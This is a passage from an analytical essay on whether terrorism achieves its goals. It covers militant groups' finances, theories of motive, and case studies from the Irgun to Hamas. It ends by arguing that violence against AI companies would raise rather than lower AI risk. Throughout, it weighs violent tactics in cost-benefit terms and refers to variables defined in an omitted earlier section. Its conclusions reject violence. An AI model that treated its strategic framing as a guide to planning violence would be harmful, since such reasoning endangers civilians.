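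In real groups, people do steal from the budget. In *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel try to explain why operatives are so often short of cash in organisations that seem to have plenty. In their model, leaders send money through middlemen, who are tempted to keep some of it, and security concerns keep the leaders from checking properly. If the middlemen are greedy enough and the budget is tight enough, the leaders stop funding attacks altogether. A group can lose money to theft, spend more on preventing it, and leave some plans unfunded because it can't trust anyone with the cash.

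This probably explains why so many violent groups have been bureaucratic. Shapiro mentions al-Qaeda units in Africa in the early 1990s that had to file detailed expense reports. His book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* traces the problem back to the 1880s and uses more than a hundred terrorists' autobiographies to show how common bureaucracy has been. RAND points out that written records also put a group's future operations at risk because the enemy may capture them, as happened with the hard drive from Anbar.

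Higher pay wouldn't solve the problem because, as RAND explains, armed groups that offer high wages attract opportunists who are hard to discipline and often abuse civilians. Low pay helps screen them out, but then a militant group can't simply hire good managers on the open market the way a lawful campaign can.

If an underground group loses a third of its spending to theft, monitoring and poor communication, the remaining two-thirds would have to be one and a half times as productive per unit as lawful spending to achieve the same result. Any backlash or risk to the group's other resources would raise that requirement further.

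### What makes groups switch tactics

Groups that waste money can still respond sensibly to changes in how difficult an attack is. The best-known evidence comes from Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who tracked several kinds of attack over time and looked for lasting changes after governments introduced new security measures. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) summarises their finding that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in the 1970s, but other kinds of attack increased. Enders and Sandler call this shift transference. When one kind of attack becomes harder, the others become relatively more attractive.

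Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found that policy measures significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings, so it isn't certain that the detectors led terrorists to give up hijacking. The broader finding is that protecting one kind of target can move some of the violence elsewhere. When it does, a government that counts only the attacks it prevented will overestimate what the security measure achieved.

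Gleditsch and colleagues tested a more ambitious version of the idea, that terrorism has been replacing civil war. They treat terrorism as indirect violence, in which the people attacked are not the main audience. They measure it with the Global Terrorism Database, although they accept that some incidents in it don't fit this definition. Nearly all the growth in terrorism since the mid-2000s happened in countries that already had a civil war, not in countries at peace, where it should have grown most if it were replacing war. Countries with civil wars have accounted for more than 80 percent of recorded attacks since the American invasion of Iraq. Terrorism also declined after wars ended.

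So terrorism and conventional warfare look more like complements, meaning that each makes the other more effective. The Tamil Tigers fought a conventional war in northern Sri Lanka while sending suicide bombers to the capital, and the bombings drew government forces away from the front. It is harder to show that terrorism generally makes rebel armies more effective because, as Gleditsch and colleagues acknowledge, a more intense war could produce more of both kinds of violence even if neither helped the other.

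Rebels' growing weakness may explain part of the increase. The typical rebel group had about three and a half times as many troops relative to the government before 2000 as it did afterwards. The researchers estimate that this change alone would produce about 300 extra terrorist attacks between 2000 and 2011, a small part of the total rise. They also cite Polo and González, who found that rebels become more likely to use terrorism after battlefield losses. That fits Bueno de Mesquita's model, but the Tamil Tigers relied relatively less on terrorism as the army closed in on them.

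If terrorism works best alongside an army, it is less useful to an agent without one. Drawing troops away from a front helps only a group that is fighting there. An organisation that wants a law repealed would not benefit from this, so its Δ should be lower than a rebel army's.

Outside support also seems to affect whether rebels target civilians. In *Diplomatic Statements and the Strategic Use of Terrorism in Civil Wars*, Levy, Dudley and colleagues (2025) modelled rebels who choose between civilian and military targets. In the model, material aid changes the trade-off between the two, and rebels turn towards military targets. Diplomatic support has the same effect before any aid arrives, because rebels expect aid to follow. Using United Nations resolutions and a case study of South Africa, they found that both kinds of support were associated with less reliance on violence against civilians.

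Foreign governments may prefer to back rebels who are already becoming more restrained, which would produce the same pattern. Still, the result suggests that at least some groups attack civilians because they lack a better option, and stop when they get one. In the budget condition, foreign support raises λ and gives the group more to lose.

Levy and colleagues treat the two kinds of target as substitutes, while Gleditsch and colleagues find that they are mostly complements. Both findings can be right, because an escalating war can increase every kind of violence while a group still changes the mix when one kind becomes more useful than another.

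None of this identifies the goal a group is pursuing, since someone who joined for friendship or fame would also avoid a well-guarded airport. Choices where the stated goal and other motives would favor different actions help show what the violence is for.

### Abrahms's seven puzzles

Max Abrahms collected such choices in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008). The target was the "strategic model", in which terrorists are rational people who choose violence mainly for political ends. Abrahms described seven habits of terrorist organizations that seem to contradict it, which Gwern Branwen's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes in full:

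1. They don't achieve their stated political goals by attacking civilians.
2. They never use terrorism as a last resort, and seldom take opportunities to become peaceful political parties.
3. They reject compromises that offer significant concessions.
4. Their political platforms keep changing.
5. Most of their attacks are anonymous, so the target government can't make concessions to them.
6. Groups with identical platforms attack each other more often than their declared enemy.
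7. They resist disbanding after consistent failure, or even after their grievances have been resolved.

The puzzles vary a lot in strength. The first is weak evidence about motive, because a person can sincerely pursue a goal and fail, especially if every option is poor. The word "seldom" makes the second too sweeping, because 43 percent of the groups in Jones and Libicki's study that had ended without splintering had joined the political process.

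Rejecting a compromise can also make sense for a group that cares about its goal. Governments doubt that attackers will keep their promises, and attackers have similar reasons to doubt governments. A group that gives up its weapons may be unable to enforce the deal later. Anonymous attacks don't help a group win concessions, but they might still provoke a crackdown or spoil peace talks.

The groups' changes of platform are harder to explain away, partly because members have complained about them. Branwen quotes an al-Qaeda strategist, Abul-Walid, who criticised the organisation's "hasty changing of strategic targets" and thought the result was chaos. Lawful parties also change their programmes, but usually to win more votes.

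The last puzzle is the most revealing because a group that carries on after its grievances have been resolved can't be doing so for its stated goal. It might keep its weapons for a while in case the government goes back on its word, but that doesn't justify more attacks.

### Belonging, status and survival

Abrahms's explanation is that people join terrorist organisations mainly for close ties with other members. Branwen agrees and argues more bluntly that terrorism is a form of socialising and status-seeking.

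Mauricio Florez-Morris studied members of three Colombian guerrilla groups who stayed until their groups demobilised. They stayed for social and practical reasons, because they shared their group's beliefs, and because belonging made them feel important. Marc Sageman described how friendships within jihadist circles grew more intense as outside friendships lost their value. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw wrote that recruits are often attracted first to the group itself, and less to its ideology or violence.

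The payrolls from Anbar are consistent with this, since people who accept low pay and a high risk of death must be getting something else. But that need not be friendship, as RAND lists possible motives including religious and political beliefs, tribal issues, revenge and a desire for notoriety. The pay data are fairly good evidence against money as the motive, but they don't show which of the others drew people in.

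Branwen also treats the groups' waste and infighting as signs that they aren't serious about their goals. This argument is less persuasive, because in Shapiro's account even a serious group would waste money and quarrel over tactics. We would expect leaders who care about results but can't trust their staff to require expense reports.

A bigger difficulty is that a member's reason for joining may differ from the organisation's reason for fighting. Many soldiers in national armies fight for their comrades, but the government that sends them usually has another purpose. The psychologist Ariel Merari, whose work Branwen cites, studied Palestinian suicide attackers and held the organisations that recruited them mostly responsible. Trainers built up mutual commitment within small cells. If leaders cultivate belonging because it produces willing attackers, belonging explains why the attackers are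 willing but not why the leaders want attacks.

The wish to belong also doesn't explain the violence, because people can find friends and status in churches, football clubs and peaceful political movements, and almost everyone who wants to belong somewhere joins one of those. At most, it explains why people who have already met a violent group find it hard to leave.

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) welcomed Abrahms's challenge to rational-choice accounts but thought it went too far in rejecting the strategic model. They argued that the puzzling habits can be strategic given the relationships inside a group, especially between leaders and the people they depend on. The Ulster Volunteer Force fits this description. Punishing members for harmful attacks would have served the cause, but the leaders risked losing their followers if they did so.

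The same reasoning could explain several of the puzzles. A leader may refuse a good offer because the most committed members would leave for a rival. Two groups with the same platform have the same potential recruits and donors, which gives them a reason to fight each other. The evidence for outbidding, in which groups use violence to compete for supporters, is mixed, though. Conrad and Greene note that earlier tests found limited support for it. They suggest that those tests measured the wrong outcome, since competition should affect the kind of violence groups use more than the amount.

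Survival can be a sensible intermediate aim, because an organisation that has collapsed can't achieve anything. But this defence is easily stretched to justify any choice a group makes. Terrorism may help some rebel groups last longer without helping them win, and a leader whose income and reputation depend on the group could be satisfied with that.

Abrahms and Branwen think much of the groups' conduct isn't strategic, while Chenoweth and colleagues think it can be strategic given a group's internal politics. The two views are fairly close, because in many of these cases either explanation could hold even if the violence did nothing to advance the group's stated goal.

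### What follows from the popularity of terrorism

One argument that a capable agent would choose terrorism is that many groups have chosen it. These groups knew their situations better than outsiders do, and their members risked their lives by choosing terrorism. How much their choice counts as evidence depends on why they made it.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that terrorism is the best way for a certain group to reach its goal, and then learns that the group has chosen terrorism. If groups care mostly about their goals, they might choose it 60 percent of the time when it is the best way and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. The chance that it is the best way then rises to

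(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20,

or 60 percent. But if belonging, status or internal politics would lead groups to choose terrorism 50 percent of the time even when it isn't the best way, the chance rises only to 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23 percent. The group's choice would then be almost no evidence at all.

The same doubt weakens part of the case against terrorism. If groups weren't pursuing their stated goals, their failure to achieve them is only weak evidence that terrorism doesn't work. A more single-minded agent might accept good offers, keep its demands consistent and stop when it had won, and a government might eventually notice that it behaved this way.

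But many of the obstacles don't depend on the attacker's motives. Voters who see dead civilians don't know whether the killers wanted friendship or a change in the law. The government has to worry about imitators in either case, and the police want a group's records whether or not it is sincere. An unconstrained optimiser would not benefit from the social rewards that attract many people to terrorism, but would still face most of the drawbacks.

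The optimiser would also have a staffing problem. Al-Qaeda in Iraq could pay its members so little because they were getting something other than money from the group. An optimiser with no need to belong could still recruit people who had that need, and at similarly low wages. But many of them would want more violence than its goal required, and to hold them back it would have to pay for supervision and accept the risk of keeping records.

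## The strongest cases for and against

People who think terrorism works usually cite the same few campaigns. Jewish militants fought the British in Palestine, and Britain left. France left Algeria, and the Americans left Lebanon. Apartheid ended in South Africa, and the party that once spoke for the IRA now helps to govern Northern Ireland. An organisation that wants a law repealed might fairly ask why it shouldn't copy these campaigns, whatever terrorism's average results.

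The historian Richard English, in *Does Terrorism Work? A History* (2016), uses four categories of success, which Scott Romaniuk (2018) lists in a review. A strategic victory achieves the group's central goal. The Irish Times (2024), in an article on English's later book about counter-terrorism, explains that a partial strategic victory can mean achieving that goal to some extent, achieving secondary goals, or stopping the opponent from winning. Tactical success includes publicity, temporary concessions and control over a population. The fourth category is the rewards of the struggle itself, such as comradeship. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (2016), reviewing the book for the *London Review of Books*, objected that comradeship is at best a side effect and not a way in which terrorism works. An unconstrained optimiser has no need to belong, so it would not count comradeship as success either.

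A clear victory proves that terrorism can succeed, and a good history of it can show how, but neither shows how often terrorism succeeds. The small share of groups that won in Cronin's study could still amount to about 20, enough to fill a long book with victories alone. A case also can't show whether the same people would have done better by other means, because we can observe only the outcome of the means they chose.

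### The British leave Palestine

The Irgun and a smaller group, Lehi, wanted to drive the British out of Palestine and found a Jewish state. According to the History News Network, Jewish militants killed about 140 British soldiers and police officers and dozens of civilian bystanders between 1944 and 1947. Britain announced its withdrawal in 1947, and Israel declared independence the following May. The Irgun got a Jewish state, but not all the territory it had claimed, which included all of Palestine and the land east of the Jordan.

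The British government partly blamed the violence for its withdrawal from Palestine. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it noted that 338 British subjects had died there since the war and that the troops had cost taxpayers £100 million. It also said it could not justify staying because it would not force partition on a population that mostly opposed it. The government had a reason to hide that violence had worn it down, since admitting this could only encourage rebels elsewhere in the empire. The admission therefore carries some weight, even though governments don't always give their real reasons in public.

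Even Hoffman, who makes the best scholarly case for the militants, treats terrorism as only one of many factors, according to the Jewish Journal. Circumstances also favored the militants unusually well. *The effectiveness of terrorism* lists three advantages: Britain was losing interest in Palestine, it couldn't sustain enough repression to destroy the militants, and its public was becoming more sensitive to losses, especially after the Irgun hanged two British sergeants. English thinks Britain would have handed the problem to the United Nations sooner or later, and Nagel describes the Irgun as "pushing at an open door". A reviewer for the news agency JNS rejects Hoffman's argument and doubts that it would apply elsewhere even if it were right.

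If English is right, the violence mostly changed when the British withdrew. That could still have mattered a lot, since about 250,000 Jewish survivors of the war were living in camps in Europe. But British withdrawal alone didn't create a state. The Jewish Agency had spent decades building an administration, and its militia, the Haganah, did most of the fighting in 1948. The Irgun's deadliest attack killed 91 people in 1946 at the Jerusalem hotel that housed the British administration, and it led the Haganah to end its alliance with the group.

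### Algeria

Algeria is probably the strongest case for terrorism. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in 1954, wanted independence from France, and got it in 1962. It fought the French army and also killed civilians, both European settlers and Algerians who opposed it.

The FLN could not defeat the French army, and Nagel attributes its success to a difference in motivation. The French response was so brutal that the French public eventually stopped supporting it, and President de Gaulle realised that people in France were unwilling to keep fighting for the settlers. Nagel doubts that Algeria could have become independent soon without violence, but does not say the same of Israel.

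It is less clear how much the attacks on civilians contributed. In 1957 the French army destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers, so the best-known part of the terrorist campaign ended in tactical defeat. The historian Matthew Connelly has stressed the FLN's diplomacy, which turned foreign governments and the United Nations against France. Someone who gives more weight to French torture and repression could reply that terrorism helped provoke them.

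France also gave up Morocco and Tunisia in 1956 and most of its other African colonies in 1960, after much less fighting. But Algeria had about a million settlers and was legally part of France, which made it harder to give up. The war in Algeria may have persuaded the French to let the other colonies go. Estimates of Algerian deaths range from several hundred thousand to 1.5 million, the Algerian government's figure. The FLN could survive losses on that scale because it had the support of much of the population, which a small organisation with a budget of a hundred units does not have.

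Fortna's comparison of 104 rebel groups doesn't include Algeria. Its data start in 1989, so they leave out the rebels who won independence from colonial powers, as Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* points out. The study may understate how well terrorism worked against empires, but it is still a better guide to the present, when very few groups are fighting one.

### Lebanon, 1984

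In October 1983, suicide attackers in Beirut killed 241 American service members and 58 French soldiers in a multinational peacekeeping force. The force had left by the end of March 1984. The attackers wanted foreign troops out of Lebanon, and they achieved that goal in about five months with very few people. Historians usually attribute the attacks to the militants who became Hezbollah, which formally announced itself in 1985, with Iranian support. Hezbollah also wanted an Islamic state in Lebanon, which it has never achieved.

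The dead were soldiers, not civilians, and the bombing wasn't the only reason for the withdrawal. The peacekeepers were there to support the Lebanese government, whose army fell apart in February 1984 when militias took over west Beirut. President Reagan ordered the Marines to ships offshore the next day. The bombing had already made Congress impatient with the mission, and historians disagree about whether the Marines would have stayed much longer if it hadn't happened. The United States also had little at stake in Lebanon, so it gave up little by withdrawing.

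### The ANC in South Africa

The African National Congress wanted to end white minority rule, and in 1994 it won South Africa's first election open to all races. It had relied on lawful protest and civil disobedience for almost fifty years before the government banned it in 1960. Its leaders founded an armed wing the next year.

At his trial in 1964, Nelson Mandela said that Umkhonto we Sizwe, the armed group he helped found, had considered sabotage, guerrilla warfare, terrorism and open revolution. He said it chose sabotage because sabotage did not involve killing people and offered the best hope for future relations between the races. Few groups have left such a clear record of choosing a method as a means to their goal. Mandela had moral reasons too, but the argument about race relations would also apply to an agent without scruples that wanted to govern the country afterwards.

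The ANC's armed wing did kill civilians later, including some of the 19 people who died in a 1983 bombing in Pretoria, but these attacks were a small part of the struggle. The armed wing never came close to threatening the South African army, and historians dispute whether it did much beyond raising morale and keeping the ANC popular with young activists. The government also faced strikes, consumer boycotts, the township uprisings of the 1980s, foreign sanctions, and the refusal of foreign banks to renew loans in 1985. The end of the Cold War then made it less afraid of the ANC's communist allies. The ANC suspended its armed struggle in August 1990, before it had negotiated the terms of majority rule. It won a complete strategic victory, but terrorism deserves very little of the credit.

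### The IRA and the 1998 agreement

The Provisional IRA killed about 1,700 people over nearly three decades. It wanted Britain to leave Northern Ireland and the island to become one country. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement keeps Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless a majority there votes to leave. According to a review in The Irish Times, English concludes that the IRA won no strategic victory but had some success in the other three categories. Its prisoners went free early, and its political ally Sinn Féin entered government and has provided Northern Ireland's first minister since 2024.

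The IRA's campaign put pressure on the British government, which was the wrong target. English argues that the main obstacle to a united Ireland was that most people in Northern Ireland wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Even a British government desperate for peace couldn't change their minds, and the violence may have made them more determined to stay.

Tony Blair, the prime minister who negotiated the agreement, provided the best evidence that violence got the IRA something. Nagel quotes him recalling that the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), which wanted a united Ireland by peaceful means, kept complaining, "If we had weapons you'd treat us more seriously". Blair thought there was some truth in this. The government gave Sinn Féin more attention because Sinn Féin's allies could end the violence and the SDLP couldn't.

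Sinn Féin's gains from that attention look less impressive beside the 1973 Sunningdale agreement, in which moderate unionists and the SDLP agreed to share power, with a council linking the north and south of Ireland. The IRA opposed the arrangement, and a strike by unionist workers brought it down within months. The SDLP politician Seamus Mallon later called the 1998 agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners". Many people believe that peace on similar terms could have come much earlier without terrorism. English takes no position on this, and it is hard to settle because some unionists accepted power-sharing in 1998 in order to stop the IRA.

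Spain allows a rough comparison between terrorism and peaceful methods. The Basque group ETA intensified its attacks after a democratic government gave the region considerable autonomy, and it gave up violence in 2011 without winning an independent state. Catalonia is not independent either, but English observes that its separatists, who faced the same government without using violence, did much better at winning local support for full independence. The two regions also differ in other ways.

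### The 11 September attacks and the leverage argument

The governments that left Palestine, Algeria and Lebanon gave up territory that most of their voters could live without. Osama bin Laden hoped that the United States would likewise leave the Middle East. English reports that the American withdrawals from Lebanon and later Somalia, and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, encouraged him. But the attacks that preceded those withdrawals had killed soldiers on distant missions. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on American soil, most of them civilians, and gave Americans a much stronger reason to fight.

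Some people consider the 9/11 attacks a success because they cost al-Qaeda so little. The 9/11 Commission estimated that al-Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on them. By 2015, estimates of what the United States had spent on the "war on terror" ranged from $1.6 trillion to $5 trillion, according to Defense One. That is about $3 million to $12 million for every dollar al-Qaeda spent, and bin Laden boasted of this kind of ratio in 2004.

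The outlay understates what the attacks required. The commission also reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year to sustain itself. The ratio would still be enormous with that spending included, but the enemy's spending is not part of the condition for choosing violence. Suppose the organisation that wants a law repealed uses 10 units on an attack, and the government spends 10,000 on security in response. If the chance of repeal does not change, Δ is zero and the attack has not advanced the organisation's goal.

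Some of the money pays people to hunt the attackers. If the 10,000 units make it certain that the police will put the organisation out of action, the attack has to raise the chance of repeal by 20 points instead of 11. The figure that seems to prove the attack's efficiency would then partly measure the retaliation it caused.

An enemy's heavy spending could help an attacker if it forced the enemy to give in, as bin Laden thought had happened to the Soviet Union. But even $5 trillion was less than 3 percent of what the American economy produced from 2001 to 2014. The United States could also cut the spending at any time without meeting any demands, so the expense put little pressure on it to comply.

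In Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?*, Abrahms argues that harming America did not necessarily help al-Qaeda, since making airline passengers remove their shoes does not change American policy in the Middle East. Al-Qaeda's stated goals support his argument.

| What al-Qaeda wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| American forces out of the Middle East | The American presence in the Persian Gulf grew fifteenfold, by Abrahms's account |
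| American troops out of Saudi Arabia | They left in 2003, and some returned in 2019 |
| An end to sanctions on Iraq | The UN lifted most of them in May 2003, after the United States had invaded |
| An end to American support for Israel | It continued |
| The fall of the Saudi monarchy and similar governments | The monarchy survived |
| A caliphate (a single Islamic state) | Islamic State, a rival, declared one in 2014 and lost its last territory there in 2019 |

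The best evidence that the attacks achieved something is that American troops left Saudi Arabia and the sanctions on Iraq ended. Charles Hope argued in a letter replying to Nagel's review that the United States met these two demands of bin Laden's by invading Iraq. But both changes happened because American soldiers had occupied a large Arab country and removed the government that the troops and sanctions were there to contain, and bin Laden would hardly have chosen that route.

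Al-Qaeda may have wanted the United States to invade Muslim countries. A version of its strategy published in 2005 began with provoking the United States into attacking the Muslim world, in order to draw it into a war closer to home. But the invasions had already happened by then, so the plan may have been an attempt to make a setback look deliberate. Even if the plan was genuine, it could succeed only if the war led to American withdrawal and Islamic rule. English suggests that the rise of Islamic State may have been partly welcome to al-Qaeda, but the two groups were soon killing each other's members.

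Al-Qaeda lost its base in Afghanistan within months of the September 11 attacks, and the United States killed bin Laden in 2011 and his successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in 2022. The Taliban regained the country in 2021, but they had controlled most of it before the attacks. Al-Zawahiri had spent decades trying to bring down Egypt's government, but in 2011 mostly unarmed crowds drove out President Hosni Mubarak in eighteen days.

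### Aum Shinrikyo

Lack of money or talent can't explain every failure. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had tens of thousands of followers, including graduates of leading science departments. Most estimates put its wealth at several hundred million dollars or more. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected the movement to rule after an apocalypse. All 25 candidates the movement ran for parliament in 1990 lost.

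Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years preparing for violence. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and injured thousands. Police raided its premises two days later, and within months it had lost most of its leaders, its legal status and much of its property. Japan executed its leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve other members in 2018.

Aum is a poor example of a capable agent because its members deferred to a man with delusional beliefs. But its strategy required frightened Japanese citizens to let it govern them, and better planning would not have given them a reason to do so.

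### The PKK gives up its war

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) has fought Turkey since 1984, in a conflict that has killed tens of thousands of people. It mostly fought Turkish forces but also killed civilians. It first wanted an independent Kurdish state and later autonomy and wider rights. In May 2025 it announced that it would disband.

The PKK's leaders disagreed, at least in emphasis, about what the war had achieved. The congress that made the decision declared that the group had "fulfilled its historical mission" by breaking Turkey's policy of denying that Kurds existed as a people, according to Bianet's *Full text* of the statement.

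Abdullah Öcalan, the PKK's imprisoned founder, was less triumphant in his February 2025 statement, *Call for Peace and Democratic Society*. He wrote that the PKK had little purpose left because Turkey had stopped denying Kurdish identity and had allowed more freedom of expression. He also rejected a separate state, a federation and administrative autonomy, which were most of what the group had fought for.

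The reforms also had other causes, including Turkey's attempt to join the European Union. In English's terms, the PKK achieved a partial strategic victory at most.

Much of the Kurds' current bargaining power comes from votes. President Erdoğan could use the support of DEM, a legal pro-Kurdish party, to stay in office beyond his term limit, according to Michigan Public's *Turkey's parliament approves a pardon-like bill for thousands of PKK militants* (2026). Parliament passed that bill in August 2026 by 468 votes to 88. It suspends some sentences and postpones many prosecutions, but only once Turkey has confirmed that the PKK has fully disarmed. It excludes Öcalan and does not extend Kurdish rights. The PKK replied that its fighters would not hand over their weapons and return if they faced prison for their political views.

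Each side therefore wants the other to go first, which is the assurance problem again. In *Turkey* (2025), analysts at the Warsaw institute OSW had already doubted Ankara's promises of democracy because it was jailing opposition politicians. Disarmament has nevertheless continued. Turkish security sources reported that the PKK left 14 more shelters in northern Iraq in November, according to Xinhua's *PKK vacates 14 shelters in N. Iraq* (2026).

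### A former al-Qaeda affiliate takes Syria

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is the most striking recent example of a listed terrorist group taking power. It grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, the Nusra Front, and the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation. On 27 November 2024 it led an offensive from north-western Syria. President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December, and the HTS leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, became interim president.

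The group won by capturing cities, after years of moving away from al-Qaeda's methods. In *Redefining Global Jihad and Its Termination*, Drevon and Haenni (2022) drew on repeated interviews with its leaders to explain why it broke with al-Qaeda in 2016. The connection had helped the group survive a split with Islamic State in 2013 but brought no money or weapons. It also made other rebels afraid to ally with the group, excluded it from ceasefires, and gave Russian, Syrian and American forces a reason to attack it. The leaders had an interest in looking pragmatic to a foreign audience, but their later conduct fits their account. They suppressed al-Qaeda loyalists, set up a civilian government in the territory they held, and sought relations with Turkey and the West.

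In the budget condition, dropping al-Qaeda's name lowered d, the chance of being put out of action, and raised λ, which the name had reduced by driving away allies.

Assad's weakness also mattered a great deal. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, cites corruption, war fatigue, a neglected army and weakened allies. HTS chose a moment when Russia and Iran were preoccupied and Israel had devastated Hezbollah, according to RUSI's *The Fall of Bashar al-Assad and Syria’s Unfinished Business*. The Guardian's *Syria’s rebels had strengths* (2024) perhaps gives the most weight to the rebels' outreach to communities that had supported Assad.

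HTS was still a violent group. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *One Year Later* (2025) describes research by Aron Lund, who found that HTS came to dominate the rebellion through ideology, an early start with experienced fighters, and a willingness to crush its rivals. Its jihadist past probably helped it recruit the people who later won the war, so a defender of terrorism could argue that its early violence contributed to that victory. But Islamic State had the same advantages and used far more terror against civilians, and it had lost its territory by 2019.

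### The disputed balance of 7 October

Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 is the hardest recent case to judge, because the outcome is still changing and the two sides measure it differently. Hamas wants to replace Israel with an Islamic state in all of historic Palestine, and it is no closer to that goal. The war that followed killed tens of thousands of Palestinians, destroyed much of Gaza and caused famine in parts of it. Israel also badly weakened Hamas's allies, Hezbollah and Iran.

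Hamas achieved some of what Richard English calls tactical success. Israel released thousands of Palestinian prisoners and detainees in exchange for hostages, and several Western governments recognised a Palestinian state. Hamas also survived. Three months into the ceasefire, Satloff (2025) wrote in *The Hamas-Israel War* that Hamas still controlled nearly half of Gaza and that neither side could claim a decisive victory. By his count, Israel had achieved two of its five war aims. The Hamas leader Khalil al-Hayya called the result "a victory for resistance and steadfastness".

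That claim defines success as preventing Israel from destroying Hamas. But before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israel was not trying to destroy Hamas with anything like the force it used afterwards. An agent can't count surviving a danger it created as a gain.

By August 2026 Hamas had lost much of its leadership but was still recruiting, paying salaries and collecting taxes, according to *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* (Crissy and Halabi, 2026). *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan, but no word from Israel* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that in July Hamas said it would hand its weapons to a Palestinian committee while Israeli forces gradually withdrew. An Israeli source objected that the deal did not properly ensure Gaza's demilitarisation. An official of the Board of Peace, which oversees the plan, later blamed Israel's government for the delay in starting disarmament, according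 to *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework* (The Jerusalem Post).

*Red Teaming Hamas' Options* (Jenkins, 2026) asks whether Hamas miscalculated or whether the bloodshed served its long-term goals by sustaining hatred of Israel and support for armed resistance. If Hamas values continuing the struggle for its own sake, the attack may have succeeded by Hamas' standards. If Hamas wants a Palestinian state, the attack succeeds only if the hatred leads to one, and so far the Israeli public and parliament have both moved further away from accepting one.

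## Whether very high stakes change the answer

Most groups that have used terrorism were fighting over territory or the government of one country. Someone who expects a catastrophe that would kill everyone may think those groups' failures hardly matter. They may reason that any act that might prevent the catastrophe is worth trying, however unlikely it is to work and whoever it hurts.

The argument from high stakes includes the chance that violence prevents the catastrophe but omits the chance that violence makes it more likely. A patient with a fatal disease might reasonably think this way about a drug that cures one person in ten and does nothing to the other nine. But if the drug kills the other nine sooner, its small chance of working is no longer a good enough reason to take it.

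### What larger stakes multiply

Suppose an act has a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 90 percent chance of raising it by 1 point. On average, the act raises the risk by 0.8 points. The table shows the act's expected value when avoiding the catastrophe is worth 1,000 and when it is worth 1,000,000.

| Value of avoiding the catastrophe | Expected gain | Expected harm | Net effect |
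|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 | −8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 | 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 9,000 | −8,000 |

Making the stakes a thousand times larger makes the act a thousand times worse. With either stakes, the act would need a 50 percent chance of helping the agent's goal to break even.

Larger stakes can outweigh a loss that stays the same size, such as the attacker's prison sentence. Suppose the act had a 60 percent chance of helping, so that it lowered the risk by 0.2 points on average, and that prison counted as a loss of 5 for the attacker. The act would gain only 2 at the smaller stake, which isn't enough to offset prison, but it would gain 2,000 at the larger stake, so the prison sentence would hardly matter.

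High stakes give people who already believe that violence helps a reason to ignore almost everything else, including the victims' lives. Being wrong about whether it helps then becomes much more dangerous. Even if violence does help, the budget condition still applies. A lawful campaign that lowered the risk by 0.3 points would be worth 3,000 at the larger stake, so it would still be the better choice.

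Violence could make things worse even if a catastrophe is already very likely, though some people think it couldn't. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay addressed to people who fear extinction from artificial intelligence, argues that even an increase in the risk from 98 to 99 percent would be a terrible loss. It would halve humanity's chance of survival, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the risk starts at 98 percent, the act in the table leaves an average survival chance of 1.2 percent (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), compared with 2 percent without it. The essay adds that violence might also raise the chance of outcomes worse than extinction.

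Only someone certain that the catastrophe would happen would have nothing to lose. To be that certain, they would have to rule out every lawful way of preventing it and the possibility that they had misjudged the danger.

### If they were sincere, wouldn't they be violent?

The best-known current form of the argument is a taunt aimed at researchers and campaigners who believe that AI systems much more intelligent than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Critics sometimes tell them that if they sincerely believed this, they would be attacking AI companies. Some critics conclude that the fear isn't sincere. Others conclude that because the belief would justify terrible acts, it must be wrong or nobody should voice it.

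All these conclusions assume that violence would reduce the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most prominent people to warn of extinction from AI, rejects that assumption. He points out that people who feared nuclear war in the 1940s worked for international controls instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would not have stopped countries from wanting nuclear weapons.

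Yudkowsky also thinks the taunts are informative. Some come from people who want AI development to go faster, and they would hardly encourage their opponents to do something they expected to slow it down. This is a reasonable inference about their beliefs, though they could be wrong about the effects of violence too.

In an online discussion in 2023, someone asked why violence against AI companies was taboo when it seemed to follow from views like Yudkowsky's. One participant compared this to asking why ethical vegans don't attack farmers. Many vegans consider factory farming an atrocity, yet few people take their restraint as proof that they don't believe this. Other participants expected violence to drive AI research into secrecy, or into military programmes where defeating an enemy would matter more than safety. One said they had heard people attribute the argument for violence to others,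 but had never heard anyone make it sincerely.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many more ways violence could increase the risk. Company leaders who feared for their lives might hurry to finish their systems. Companies might cancel outside audits, citing security, and treat employees who raise concerns as potential threats. Politicians might stop meeting anyone who warns about AI. The Chinese government, which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, might refuse to deal with a movement associated with it, which would make an international agreement even less likely.

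The essay gives no evidence of how likely any of this is. Evidence of backlash against other violent campaigns makes some of it plausible, but nobody has measured how violence affects the risk from AI.

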